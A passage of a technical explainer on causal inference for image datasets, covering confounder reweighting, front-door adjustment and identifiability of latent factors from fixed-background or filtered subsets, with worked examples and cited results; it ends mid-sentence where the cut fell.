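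Recent networks are sensitive to the type of camera that took a picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each of 47 encoders to search a collection for one picture of a pair, given the other. The search worked worse when the unrelated pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. For one encoder, the success rate fell from nearly perfect to less than 85 percent. Both pictures in a pair showed the same scene, so differences in what people photograph with each camera can't explain the drop.

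They also found that pictures with the same JPEG compression lie closer together in many representations, which helps recognition if the pictures belong to the same class and hurts it if they don't. Encoders trained to match images with text were the most sensitive to this effect, and self-supervised encoders, whose training alters the images heavily, were the least.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 benchmark study, lists similar factors that can accompany disease in medical images, including acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows. The evidence is not always clear-cut, however. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Probes on its representation detected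 collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 in patients with a chest drain and 0.812 in patients without one. The gap is small, and three of the five images that the team inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". A drain is also a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the disease leads to the drain, and no common cause is needed to explain why they appear together.

### Weights for a measured confounder

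If someone has recorded the confounder, we can correct the selection by counting some images more than others. The bootstrap is a statistical method that draws new datasets from an existing one, with replacement. Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, draw with unequal probabilities, which they derive from the do-calculus, so that the new dataset follows an interventional distribution. For a measured confounder U and an intervention that sets the background to b, image n gets the weight

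w_n = 1[b_n = b] / (N · P(b | u_n)).

N is the number of images in the whole dataset, and 1[b_n = b] equals 1 if image n has background b and 0 otherwise. The formula follows from the adjustment sum because each of its terms, P(x | b, u) P(u), equals P(x, b, u) / P(b | u). The numerator is the distribution of the images we have, so dividing each image's share by P(b | u) gives the distribution we want.

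In the bear archive, U is the region and N is 1,000. If we leave out the factor 1/N, which is the same for every image, each image's weight is one over the share of photographs from its region that have snow.

| Region | Snow photographs | P(snow given region) | Weight | Weighted photographs | Weighted bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 300 |
| South | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
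| Total | 500 | | | 1,000 | 350 |

The weighted share of bears is 350/1,000 = 0.35, the same as the adjustment formula gives. Unlike the formula, weighting also gives us a set of pictures on which we can train any network without changing its code. In a new dataset of 1,000 draws, each southern snow picture appears about five times.

Little and Badawy apply the weights to the label instead of the background because they want to train classifiers. They made a set of images of the digits 2 and 6 in which brightness was a confounder. An ordinary random forest scored 96 percent on test images with the same confounding but 58 percent on images without it. With causal bootstrapping, it scored 97 and 93 percent. The gain was smaller on real voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, where accuracy on test data without confounding rose from 57 to 69 percent.

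The method assumes that the causal graph is right and that the recorded variables block every back-door path. It also needs overlap, because if there were no southern snow pictures, the procedure would still produce a dataset, but all its pictures would be northern. With many confounders, P(b | u) becomes hard to estimate, and errors in small probabilities become large errors in the weights.

Large weights also raise the variance, even when they are correct. The 500 snow pictures are equivalent to 320 equally weighted ones by a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Suppose instead that only 1 percent of southern photographs had snow, leaving five snowy ones, each with a weight of 100. If bears appear in 10 percent of such pictures, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five has one, which makes the estimate 0.30. One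 bear raises it to 0.40. The estimate averages to the correct value, 0.35, over many such archives, but no single archive gives that value.

Drawing more copies doesn't reduce this variance, because the copies add no new information. They can also make a test too easy, since a network may have memorised a picture during training and then see a copy of it in the test set. Little and Badawy therefore recommend keeping all copies of a picture together, in either the training set or the test set.

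### Two hospitals and a deep network

In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021), Gowda, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on deep networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston and another at Stanford. They sampled the training images so that 95 percent of those with the condition came from Boston and 95 percent of those without it came from Stanford. They then measured the AUC on images in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, images in which the relation was reversed, and images from a third source.

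| Training method | Unrelated | Reversed | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Upsampling rare combinations | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Causal bootstrapping | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

An AUC of 0.091 is far worse than guessing. The ordinary network had learned to rank patients mainly by hospital, so it put most of the healthy patients above the sick ones once the relation between hospital and diagnosis was reversed. Causal bootstrapping removed this dependence, but so did repeating the rare combinations of diagnosis and hospital until they were as common as the others. With a single known confounder, the causal weights had no advantage over this repetition.

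Gowda and colleagues repeated the comparison on other collections, including satellite images and microscope images of tumour tissue. Ordinary networks relied more on the confounder in tasks where the true signal was harder to learn. This fits the hip X-ray results, where the model that lost its accuracy had seen only 572 fractures in training, all at low resolution.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

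Suppose we lost the bear archive's notes on region. It would still contain 250 photographs with snow and a bear, and setting the background to snow would not change these. In the 500 snowless photographs, it might add or remove bears, and we couldn't tell from the archive how many would then have one. P(bear | do(snow)) could therefore be anywhere from 250/1,000 to 750/1,000. Statisticians call such limits Manski bounds.

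Chen and colleagues show the same ambiguity in image generators. Several causal models can fit a collection of coloured digits equally well but predict different colours after an intervention. Retraining one existing causal generator from different random starting values gave nearly the same answer each time, although the Manski bounds allowed many others, so agreement between runs is not evidence that an answer is correct. Their own method, which they also call a causal bootstrap, trains a range of generators that all fit the data but give different interventional predictions, rather than reweighting the images.

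A mediator can narrow the range to a single value. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, and the front-door criterion sets three conditions for using one:

- The cause influences the outcome only through the mediator.
- No unmeasured confounder links the cause and the mediator.
- The cause blocks every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome.

Mao and Little (2024), in *Mechanism Learning*, build training sets this way. If m_n is the mediator's value for image n, the weight for setting the background to b is

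w_n = P(m_n | b) / (N · P(m_n | b_n)).

Suppose that snow could affect bears only by closing the road to a site. Roads are closed at 90 percent of snowy sites and 10 percent of snowless ones. Leaving out 1/N again, all 500 snow pictures get a weight of 1. Of the snowless pictures, 50 have a closed road and get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, while 450 have an open road and get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. In this archive, 20 percent of the snowless pictures show a bear whether the road is closed or open. The weighted number of bears is therefore 250 + 10 × 9 + 90/9 = 350 out of 1,000, or 0.35 again, and the calculation doesn't require knowing the region.

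But the conditions are hard to meet. For example, if northern crews clear their roads faster, region influences the mediator directly and the answer is wrong. The weights can also be large, since 50 snowless pictures count nine times each.

Gowda and colleagues tried the front-door weights on the X-rays from Boston and Stanford and got an AUC of 0.736 when hospital and diagnosis were unrelated and 0.739 when their relation was reversed. Upsampling is impossible here because it requires a record of the hospital. However, the mediator was simulated and matched the diagnosis 95 percent of the time, so the experiment confirms that the weights work but doesn't show that hospitals have such a variable.

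Mao and Little trained a network to classify brain haemorrhages in real CT scans, using the outlines that radiologists had drawn around the bleeding as the mediator. Another network first compressed each outline into ten numbers, because P(m | b) is too hard to estimate for a whole image. Accuracy on deconfounded test scans was 84 percent with front-door resampling and 64 percent with ordinary training. However, the team had no unconfounded scans, so they produced the test set with the same resampling method. If the outlines fail the front-door conditions, the test set is wrong in the same way as the training set. They may well fail, because the radiologists drew them on the scans, and a poor scanner could affect both the image and the outline.

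### Generating the missing images

Resampling can only repeat pictures that exist. The archive has ten southern snow pictures with a bear, and a bootstrapped dataset shows the same ten bears again and again. Bozkurt, Dance and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow*, generate new images instead. Their method, IMMD-Flow, has four steps:

1. An encoder turns every image into a vector.
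2. The method estimates the average of certain functions of these vectors under the intervention. With suitable functions, this average determines the whole distribution.
3. It takes a set of starting vectors, such as those of observed images, and shifts them gradually until their average approaches the estimate.
4. A decoder turns the shifted vectors back into images.

The second step combines two estimates. One uses weights like those of causal bootstrapping, and the other predicts the vectors from the variable being set and the confounder. The combined error is at most the product of the two errors, so the result is right if either estimate is right. This property, called double robustness, partly protects against badly estimated weights.

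In one test, the team used photographs of celebrities in which hair colour varied with sex. They aimed to generate faces of each sex with the same mix of hair colours as the whole population. With 20,000 training images and 2,000 generated ones, IMMD-Flow took about 12 minutes, while three versions of a rival method that trains a neural network for the task took between two and a half and eight hours. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, IMMD-Flow scored 11.57 and the best rival 11.50. In a similar test with coloured digits, IMMD-Flow was 11 to 42 times as fast. Once trained, the rivals produce further images more quickly.

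Bozkurt and colleagues assume overlap and a record of every confounder, as causal bootstrapping does for a measured confounder. In their tests, quality declined gradually as overlap weakened. IMMD-Flow could generate new southern snow scenes for the bear archive, but only if the archive still had its notes on region.

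## Why can a fixed-background subset identify the background factor?

Identifying the background factor doesn't require weighting the images, unlike estimating the share of bears in the archive's snow pictures, where we had to count each southern picture four times as heavily as each northern one. Ahuja and colleagues' proof has two steps. First, an autoencoder recovers all the factors, but mixed together. Then they use the fixed-background subset to separate the background from the mixture. Both steps depend on which combinations of factors occur in the data, not on how common those combinations are.

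### Recovering the factors as a mixture

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which maps an image x to a representation ẑ = f(x), and a decoder h, which reconstructs x from ẑ. Training makes h(f(x)) as close to x as possible. Even perfect reconstruction barely constrains what the coordinates of ẑ mean, because we can apply any invertible function to ẑ and let the decoder undo it. The new encoder and decoder reconstruct the images equally well, but each coordinate of the new representation may depend on brightness, size and position in some complicated way.

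Ahuja and colleagues limit this freedom by assuming that g, the process that renders the image from the factors, makes each pixel value a polynomial of degree at most p in the factors. With two factors, background brightness B and object size S, and degree 2, every pixel value is a weighted sum of the six terms 1, B, S, B², BS and S². The weights form a matrix G with a row for each pixel value and a column for each term. G must have full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. The pixel values then determine the terms, including B and S, so different factor values always produce different images. The learned decoder h has the same form, with its own matrix H.

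Under these conditions, Theorem 1 states that ẑ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This is called an affine map. Each learned coordinate is a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. The proof compares degrees:

1. Perfect reconstruction means that h(ẑ) = g(z) for every image, so H times the terms in ẑ equals G times the terms in z.
2. Because G has full column rank, we can solve for the terms in z. Each of them, including z_i and its highest power z_i^p, is therefore a polynomial of degree at most p in ẑ.
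3. Suppose that some factor z_i had degree k in ẑ, with k at least 2. Then z_i^p would have degree kp, which is greater than p and contradicts step 2.
4. Every factor is therefore a weighted sum of the learned coordinates plus a constant. Different factor values always have different representations, so we can invert this relation and write ẑ in terms of z.

The third step depends on the support of the factors. There must be some region, however small, in which the factors can vary in every direction, and the encoder's output must fill such a region too. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a region agree everywhere, so they have the same degree. The argument fails for a factor with only two values. If z is 0 for landbirds and 1 for waterbirds, then z² = z, so the degree of a polynomial in z is not well defined. The theorem therefore suits factors such as brightness, size and position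 better than the two classes of Waterbirds.

The number of pixels also limits how complicated g can be. A polynomial of degree 3 in ten factors has 286 terms, so an image must contain at least 286 numbers. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, enough for ten factors up to degree 6. Ahuja and colleagues also prove a version for polynomials with few terms, which works with fewer pixels, and an approximate version for functions that are close to a polynomial.

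### Holding one coordinate constant

After the first step, any learned coordinate has the form

ẑ_k = e·z_i + Σ_j a_j z_j + b,

where z_i is the background factor and the sum runs over all the other factors. Now take a set of images in which z_i always has the same value, z\*. Theorem 2 adds one requirement to the autoencoder, which is that some coordinate ẑ_k must be constant on this set. We have to know which images belong to the set, but we don't need to know what they have in common or what value it takes.

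The rest of the proof is short:

1. Within the set, ẑ_k is constant because we required it, and e·z\* is constant because z_i doesn't vary. The sum Σ_j a_j z_j must therefore be constant too.
2. Compare two points in the support of the set that differ only in factor j, by an amount θ. The sum differs between them by a_j·θ. Since it is constant, a_j = 0.
3. The same comparison for each of the other factors leaves ẑ_k = e·z_i + b.

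The weight e can't be zero, because an invertible matrix has no row of zeros. The coordinate therefore equals the background factor up to shift and scale.

This also holds for images outside the set, because Theorem 1 gives the same weights for the whole dataset. Images of a single brightness can therefore determine a coordinate that measures every brightness. We use the set to find the weighted sum that does not depend on the other factors, and the remaining images to find how that sum changes with the background. If we have such a set for each of several factors, we can identify each factor in the same way.

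### What the subset has to contain

Only the second step of this proof depends on what else varies in the set. In Ahuja and colleagues' notation, z_i equals z\* in this set, and the remaining factors, z_-i, follow a distribution P^(i).

P^(i) is P(z_-i | do(z_i = z\*)) for a do-intervention and the observational conditional P(z_-i | z_i = z\*) for a fixed-background subset. The two distributions can differ a lot, as they did for snow and bears, but the proof uses only the support of P^(i).

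Assumption 3 states what this support must look like. It must contain a region in which the other factors can move in every direction.

Suppose that an archive has only two factors, brightness and size, and that most of its dark pictures show large objects. We select 100 pictures with brightness 0.3. In 90 of them the object has size 3, in eight it has size 2, and in two it has size 1. If eB + aS + b is constant on these pictures, then

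0.3e + 3a + b = 0.3e + 2a + b,

so a = 0. The equation would be the same if 90 pictures had size 1, or if someone had darkened the background of every picture in the archive and so kept the archive's own mix of sizes. The correlation between brightness and size does no harm here. Strictly, Assumption 3 calls for a continuous range of sizes, but once Theorem 1 has shown that the coordinate is a weighted sum, two sizes are enough.

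If all 100 pictures have size 3, however, the term 3a is the same for every picture, whatever the value of a. So even a coordinate that measures only size passes the test, and selecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't change this. If every brightness in the archive comes with exactly one size, Theorem 1 also fails, because the pairs of brightness and size lie on a curve instead of filling a region.

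With three or more factors, it isn't enough for each non-background factor to vary. Suppose we also record the object's height in the frame, T, and larger objects always appear lower, with S + 2T = 10 in every selected picture. Size and height both vary, but B + S + 2T is constant on the subset and depends on all three factors. We would need at least one picture where S + 2T is not 10.

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, explain why the origin of the subset matters little. They trace identification to properties that stay the same across groups of data, and show that these groups need not come from a causal intervention. They obtain 31 earlier identification results as special cases. Their definition includes a condition similar to Assumption 3, that the shared property must fail if a learned function depends on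 any factor that isn't part of it. In a test on synthetic data, methods whose theory assumes interventions still identified the variables when the data had only an invariance of distribution. Yao and colleagues treat finding the arrows between the variables as a separate problem, which takes further causal assumptions.

### Selecting a band of brightness

Almost no two photographs have exactly the same background brightness, so in practice we would select all images whose brightness is within some distance δ of a target value. Brightness would still vary a little among these images. Ahuja and colleagues don't cover this case, and the calculation below is not theirs.

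Suppose that the first step has succeeded, so that we can form any weighted sum of brightness and size. Within the band, none of these sums is exactly constant, so we look for the one that varies least. To exclude the sum whose weights are all zero, we fix the weight on brightness at 1 and choose only the weight a on size:

Var(B + aS) = Var(B) + 2a·Cov(B, S) + a²·Var(S).

This is smallest when

a = −Cov(B, S) / Var(S),

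with the covariance and the variance both taken within the band. Correct identification would need a = 0. If brighter pictures in the band tend to show larger objects, subtracting a little of the size cancels some of the remaining variation in brightness, so the least-varying coordinate includes some size.

The error is limited by the width of the band. The standard deviation of brightness within it is at most δ, so a is never further from zero than δ divided by the standard deviation of size. It is often much closer. Take an archive of 10,000 images with brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let size equal brightness plus an independent random part with a standard deviation of 0.2. Within a band, Var(B) and Cov(B, S) are both δ²/3, so

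a = −(δ²/3) / (δ²/3 + 0.04).

For narrow bands, halving the width therefore reduces the error to about a quarter. It also halves the number of images.

Having fewer images matters because a real network measures brightness imperfectly. The last column of the table assumes that the network's brightness coordinate contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Since −a is the slope of a regression of brightness on size, the usual formula for the standard error of a slope applies.

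| Half-width δ | Images in the band | Weight on size | Standard error of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (whole archive) | 10,000 | −0.676 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 4,000 | −0.250 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | −0.077 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | −0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 200 | −0.001 | 0.035 |

With a half-width of 0.20, the coordinate still depends noticeably on size. With a half-width of 0.01, the systematic error is almost zero, but chance can easily produce a weight of 0.03 in either direction. The combined error is smallest for a half-width between 0.03 and 0.04. In a larger archive, the best band would be narrower.

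Assumption 3 requires size to vary at a given brightness, and the random part of size provides that variation. Without it, size would equal brightness, and a would be −1 however narrow the band.

A category such as "water" covers a wide range of backgrounds. Lakes and oceans differ in brightness and texture, and if these details vary with the birds in front of them, the least-varying coordinate will include some information about the birds.

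### When g is not a polynomial

Real images rarely follow a low-degree polynomial. In a simple drawing of a ball, for example, a pixel changes abruptly when the ball's edge crosses it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also consider any g that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. For such g, Theorem 1 no longer applies, and a single fixed background value is not enough to identify the background factor.

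A counterexample shows what can go wrong when g is not polynomial. Suppose a representation equals the true factors on the fixed-background subset but scrambles them invertibly on all other images. The decoder can undo the scrambling, so reconstruction is perfect, and the background coordinate is constant on the subset, as required. But on images with other backgrounds, that coordinate may depend on any of the factors. If g were polynomial, what we learn at one background brightness would carry over to the rest, but here it applies only to the subset.

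Theorem 7 solves this by using many fixed values. It requires a coordinate that is constant within each subset, though the constant may differ between subsets. At each selected brightness, the coordinate then doesn't respond to the other factors. If its second derivatives are at most L, its response to those factors is at most ε within a distance of ε/L from a selected brightness. If every brightness is that close to a selected one, the coordinate depends almost entirely on the background. The result is weaker than Theorem 2 because the coordinate may stretch some parts of the brightness scale and compress others.

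The theorem assumes that the fixed values are a random sample. For brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, its formula requires 117 values for the guarantee to hold with 95 percent probability. Someone who can choose the values needs far fewer, because the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 put every brightness within 0.1 of a chosen one.

For selected subsets, Assumption 8 is harder to satisfy than Assumption 3. It is the overlap requirement again, since the other factors must have the same support at every fixed background value as in the full observational data. Assumption 3 is satisfied if size varies a little within one subset, but Assumption 8 fails if any size that occurs in the archive is missing at even one of the selected brightness levels. For example, if the archive has no large objects on dark backgrounds, selecting dark backgrounds will not produce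 any, whereas darkening the background of existing pictures would.

The proof doesn't seem to use all of Assumption 8. For each image in the archive, it requires a point at a selected brightness with the same values of the other factors, close enough that there is no gap between them. An archive in which size changes gradually with brightness could meet that condition without meeting Assumption 8, but Ahuja and colleagues don't prove a version of the theorem for this case.

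### Tests with polynomials and rendered balls

Ahuja and colleagues follow the two steps of the theory in their experiments. They first train an autoencoder, then look for a function of its representation that is constant on each set with a fixed factor. They measure success by the mean correlation coefficient, which is computed by matching each true factor with a learned coordinate and averaging the strength of the correlations. A perfect score is 100.

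The first experiments used artificial data from random polynomials of degree 2 or 3, with six or ten factors and 200 numbers per observation. The factors were independent in some versions and connected by a random causal graph in others. For each factor, the team generated data in which that factor was always 2, then fitted a linear regression without an intercept to predict an arbitrary constant from these data. With an intercept, the regression could have predicted the constant with zero weight on every coordinate.

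After the first step, the mean correlation was between 60 and 80. After the second, it was between 95 and 100, including when the factors influenced each other. These results strongly support Theorem 2 where its assumptions hold. When the team replaced the polynomial decoder with an ordinary neural network, which doesn't assume the right form for g, the scores ranged from 77 to almost 100.

The theorem doesn't cover one group of results. With ten factors and degree 3, the polynomial has 286 terms, but each observation contains only 200 numbers, so G can't have full column rank. Scores in this group were still between 97 and 100 with the polynomial decoder. The proof relies on the rank condition, but the method evidently works in some cases where the condition fails.

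The second set of experiments used 64-by-64-pixel pictures of two balls, with the balls' four coordinates as factors. The decoder was a neural network. In the "independent" version, every coordinate varied freely. In the other two versions, the position of Ball 1 determined which part of the box Ball 2 could occupy, according to a linear or a nonlinear rule. The team varied the number of fixed values for each coordinate.

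| Fixed values per factor | Independent | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

The scores rise steeply up to five values, as expected from Theorem 7, and then level off well below 100. The low scores for a single value probably have a second cause. For the images, the second step used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. Such a network can match a single constant by giving the same output for every picture, but it can't match several constants this way.

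All these experiments used true interventions, in which a program set the factor to a value and generated new data. The paper and its appendix report no test on images selected from the observational data, although the theory covers that case.

Some of the results still apply to selection. When the four coordinates are independent, setting one of them gives the same distribution as selecting pictures by its value, so the "independent" column would look the same for selected subsets of equal size, apart from chance differences. The same is true of Ball 1's coordinates in the other two versions, because those coordinates have no causes.

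For Ball 2, intervening and conditioning have different effects. Under the linear rule, its horizontal coordinate lies between 0.1 and 0.5 if the two coordinates of Ball 1 add up to at least 1, and between 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. If we set the horizontal coordinate of Ball 2 to 0.3, Ball 1 can still be anywhere in its range, but if we select pictures in which it is 0.3, Ball 1 appears only in the half of its range where its coordinates add up to at least 1. The remaining variation is enough for Assumption 3 but not for Assumption 8. How much this would lower the scores is an open question, but it would be simple to test with the same program.

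### Datasets made by filtering

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use selected data and no interventions. In their example, someone filters a collection of pictures of objects, keeping only the dark red ones. They assume that this filter is noisy, so the range it selects has soft edges. For example, an image with brightness B enters the dataset with a probability proportional to exp(−(B − b)²/2σ²), where b is the target value and σ is the width of the filter.

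A soft band has an advantage over a sharp one, because we can calculate exactly how it changes the data. If p is the density of the factors in the whole archive and p_b is their density after filtering around b, then

ln p_b − ln p = constant − (B − b)²/2σ².

Size no longer appears on the right-hand side. Any correlation between brightness and size in the archive is part of both densities, so it cancels when we compare them.

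With one filtered dataset, we learn only how far each image is from b, and not in which direction. A second dataset, filtered around b′ with the same width, removes the ambiguity:

ln p_b − ln p_b′ = constant + (b − b′)·B/σ².

This is brightness up to shift and scale. We can estimate the left-hand side from images alone by training a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the whole archive. The argument requires only that g be injective and differentiable, so g need not be polynomial and the band need not be narrow.

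Rajendran and colleagues prove the general result for n factors, which they call atomic concepts. Typically n + 2 datasets are enough (the unfiltered one and n + 1 filtered ones), as long as the filters use sufficiently different combinations of factors and target values. The number of datasets needed doesn't depend on how many other factors the images have. To learn five factors out of 1,000, we would need about seven datasets, whereas most earlier results in causal representation learning would require about 1,000.

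They tested the method on synthetic data drawn from these filtered distributions. The data had three to eight factors, of which the method had to learn two to four. The mean correlation with the true factors was between 86 and 98 on the scale used above. This is closer to a test of selection than any experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, but the data were vectors of four to ten numbers, not images, and the filter had exactly the shape that the theory assumes. A person sorting photographs by eye is unlikely to apply a Gaussian filter of constant width. If the person is also more likely to keep pictures with large objects, size no longer cancels.

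*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison of densities as its central tool. It treats environments, interventions and conditioning inputs alike as "attributes" of a dataset. For each attribute, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the factors' density under that attribute and their density under a reference attribute. It proves that if two models agree on all the observed datasets, the transformation connecting their factors must preserve these ratios. The same ratios determine whether the two models also agree on unobserved datasets, such as pictures with a background that was never selected.

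Yi and colleagues' framework requires the factors to have the same support under every attribute. A soft filter meets this requirement because it makes some brightness levels rare but none impossible. A subset with exactly one brightness violates it, so their general theorems don't apply to the strict fixed-background subset, which still needs the argument from a constant coordinate.

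## What can such a subset not show about causes?

Anyone with an archive of photographs labelled by background can produce every fixed-background subset without taking another picture. If B is the background and S is the other factors, then P(S | B = b) = P(S, B = b) / P(B = b), and both terms on the right come from the observational distribution. Two causal models that agree on the observational distribution therefore agree on every subset. The labels add knowledge of which images share a background, which Theorem 2 needs to identify the background factor, but no information about whether the background influences the other factors or they influence it.

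### Two explanations for one archive

Suppose an archive has 1,000 photographs, half with a bright background and half with a dark one. Large objects appear in 300 of the 500 bright pictures and 200 of the 500 dark ones. Perhaps photographers move closer when the background is bright, which makes the object look larger, so brightness causes size. Or perhaps a large, dark object makes the camera lengthen its exposure, which brightens the background, so size causes brightness. Both explanations fit all 1,000 pictures, but they predict different results if someone were to control one of the factors while taking the pictures.

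| | If brightness causes size | If size causes brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects among the bright pictures | 60% | 60% |
| Large objects under do(bright) | 60% | 50% |
| Bright backgrounds among the pictures of large objects | 60% | 60% |
| Bright backgrounds under do(large) | 50% | 60% |

A hidden common cause could also produce this archive. In that case, both interventions would give 50 percent.

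Large objects are more common in the bright subset than in the dark one, and bright backgrounds are more common among large objects than among small ones. Someone who mistook these subsets for interventions would conclude both that brightness affects size and that size affects brightness. Without a feedback loop, at most one of these conclusions can be true.

The same ambiguity exists for continuous factors, where Theorem 2 applies. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses two normally distributed quantities, which we can call size and brightness. Size has mean 0 and variance 1, and brightness has the same distribution as size plus an independent random part with variance 1. In pictures with brightness 5, size averages 2.5. Under do(brightness = 5), it would average 2.5 if brightness causes size and 0 if size causes brightness.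 With subsets for both factors and a polynomial g, we could identify both coordinates and still not know which factor causes the other.

Some methods infer the direction of causation from observational data by making further assumptions, for example that every effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise. Their information comes from the whole archive and the assumption, so dividing the archive into subsets adds none.

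If size causes brightness, selecting bright pictures changes the distribution of size and of its causes. Suppose half of all pictures are close-ups, and large objects appear in 80 percent of close-ups and 20 percent of other pictures. If selecting bright pictures raises the share of large objects from 50 to 60 percent, it also raises the share of close-ups from 50 to 56 percent. An intervention on brightness would leave both shares at 50 percent, because changing brightness doesn't change its causes.

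### The shape of the support

Interventions can also change which combinations of factors occur at all. Ahuja and colleagues use this to identify factors when an intervention doesn't hold them at a single value. Two factors have what they call independent support if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, so that the possible pairs fill a rectangle when plotted. Correlated factors can still have independent support. In the bear archive, snow and bears are correlated, but all four combinations occur.

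When the position of Ball 1 determines which half of a box Ball 2 can occupy, the two balls don't have independent support. A perfect intervention on Ball 2 removes all of Ball 1's influence, so Ball 2 can land anywhere in its range. A weaker intervention may also be enough to make their support independent. For example, Ball 2 could still land in its usual half 70 percent of the time, as long as it could also land anywhere in the other half. If the intervened factor has the same range of values whatever the values of its causes, its support is independent of all its ancestors, meaning its causes, their causes, and so on.

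Theorem 3 uses data from such an intervention. Like Theorem 2, it builds on Theorem 1 and so requires a polynomial g. We choose one coordinate and require it to have independent support with m other coordinates in the interventional data, where m is at most the number of factors whose support is independent of the intervened one. If there are d factors, the chosen coordinate depends on at most d − m of them, and the m other coordinates depend on none of those. With four factors, the chosen coordinate may still mix two of them if m = 2, but it equals a single factor up to shift and scale if m = 3.

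Theorem 4 needs no intervention. If every pair of factors already has independent support in the observational data, we can require the same of every pair of learned coordinates, which identifies all the factors up to their order, shift and scale. For example, if the possible values of two factors form a square, rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where one coordinate can take only one value when the other is at its maximum. The only weighted sums that turn a rectangle into another upright rectangle are those that shift, stretch, flip or swap the axes, because any mixing of the two factors tilts the sides.

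Both theorems assume that each factor is bounded and can take all values close to its maximum and minimum. This assumption excludes a factor with a single fixed value, so the strict fixed-background subset needs Theorem 2.

In experiments with only observational data, Ahuja and colleagues looked for coordinates whose support was as close as possible to a rectangle, measuring closeness by the largest distance from any point in the rectangle to the nearest combination that occurred. The mean correlation with the true factors was between 91 and 99 when the factors were independent and uniformly distributed, but between 59 and 73 when a causal graph connected them and their support wasn't independent. Scores were also high for correlated uniform factors, as we would expect if the method depends on the factors' range rather than their frequencies.

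### When selection keeps the rectangle

If the combinations of two factors form a rectangle, selecting on one factor leaves a rectangle. For example, if every brightness occurs with every size, then every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 also occurs with every size. We can restrict size separately and still have a rectangle, because the overlap of two axis-aligned rectangles is a rectangle.

Selecting cases by a quantity that depends on several factors can exclude some combinations of their values. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and keeps only the cases where their sum is at least 0.8. If one factor is 0.1, the other must be at least 0.7, but if the first is 0.9, the other can have any value. An archive could have a similar gap if someone selected pictures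 by their average pixel value, which depends on both the background and the object.

Another problem arises with three factors, because Theorem 4 only covers pairs and selecting on one factor can link the other two. Suppose brightness, size and height can each be low or high, with a range of values in each half, and the number of high factors is always zero or two. Every pair of values for two factors then occurs with some value of the third, but among the dark pictures, size and height are either both low or both high.

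Selecting pictures by brightness alone doesn't create a rectangle from data that lack one. Suppose size varies between 0 and 1 and causes brightness, which always stays within 0.1 of it. Pictures with brightness 0.4 then have sizes from 0.3 to 0.5, and those with brightness 0.6 have sizes from 0.5 to 0.7. Selecting only the pictures with brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps this slanted pattern. Setting brightness at random between 0.4 and 0.6 would remove it, because every size from 0 to 1 could then occur with every brightness in that range.

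We could get a rectangle by selecting on both factors. If brightness and size both lie between 0.4 and 0.5, they can't differ by more than 0.1, so every combination occurs. But this requires knowing something about each object's size as well as the background. We also can't tell from a rectangle which factor is the cause, because it would look the same either way.

### A causal model for selected data

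Selected data can still have a causal model of their own. Pearl's equations, together with their random inputs, form a structural causal model, or SCM. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij convert an SCM for a whole population into one for a selected part of it, in three steps:

1. Combine random inputs that become dependent through the selection.
2. Replace the distribution of the inputs with their distribution given the selection.
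3. Remove the selection variable and substitute its equation wherever it appears.

In one example, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and a mechanic sees only cars that have failed to start. Suppose that 10 percent of all cars have a flat battery and, independently, 10 percent have a broken starter. Then 19 percent of cars fail to start. Of these, about 47 percent have only a flat battery, 47 percent have only a broken starter, and 5 percent have both.

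Charging the battery therefore gets about 47 percent of the mechanic's cars to start, compared with 90 percent of all cars. The mechanic can learn the right model for these cars without knowing that they were selected. The model's graph has a double-headed arrow between battery and starter. Researchers usually use such an arrow for a hidden common cause, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can also represent selection. Someone who sees only the selected data may not know whether a common cause or selection produced the association.

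The new model correctly predicts interventions on any variable that doesn't influence the selection. For variables that do, the order of selecting and intervening matters. Suppose that changing the season from winter to summer raises background brightness by 2, and that the object's brightness equals the background's plus 1 in summer, apart from random variation. We can ask two questions about pictures with a certain background brightness:

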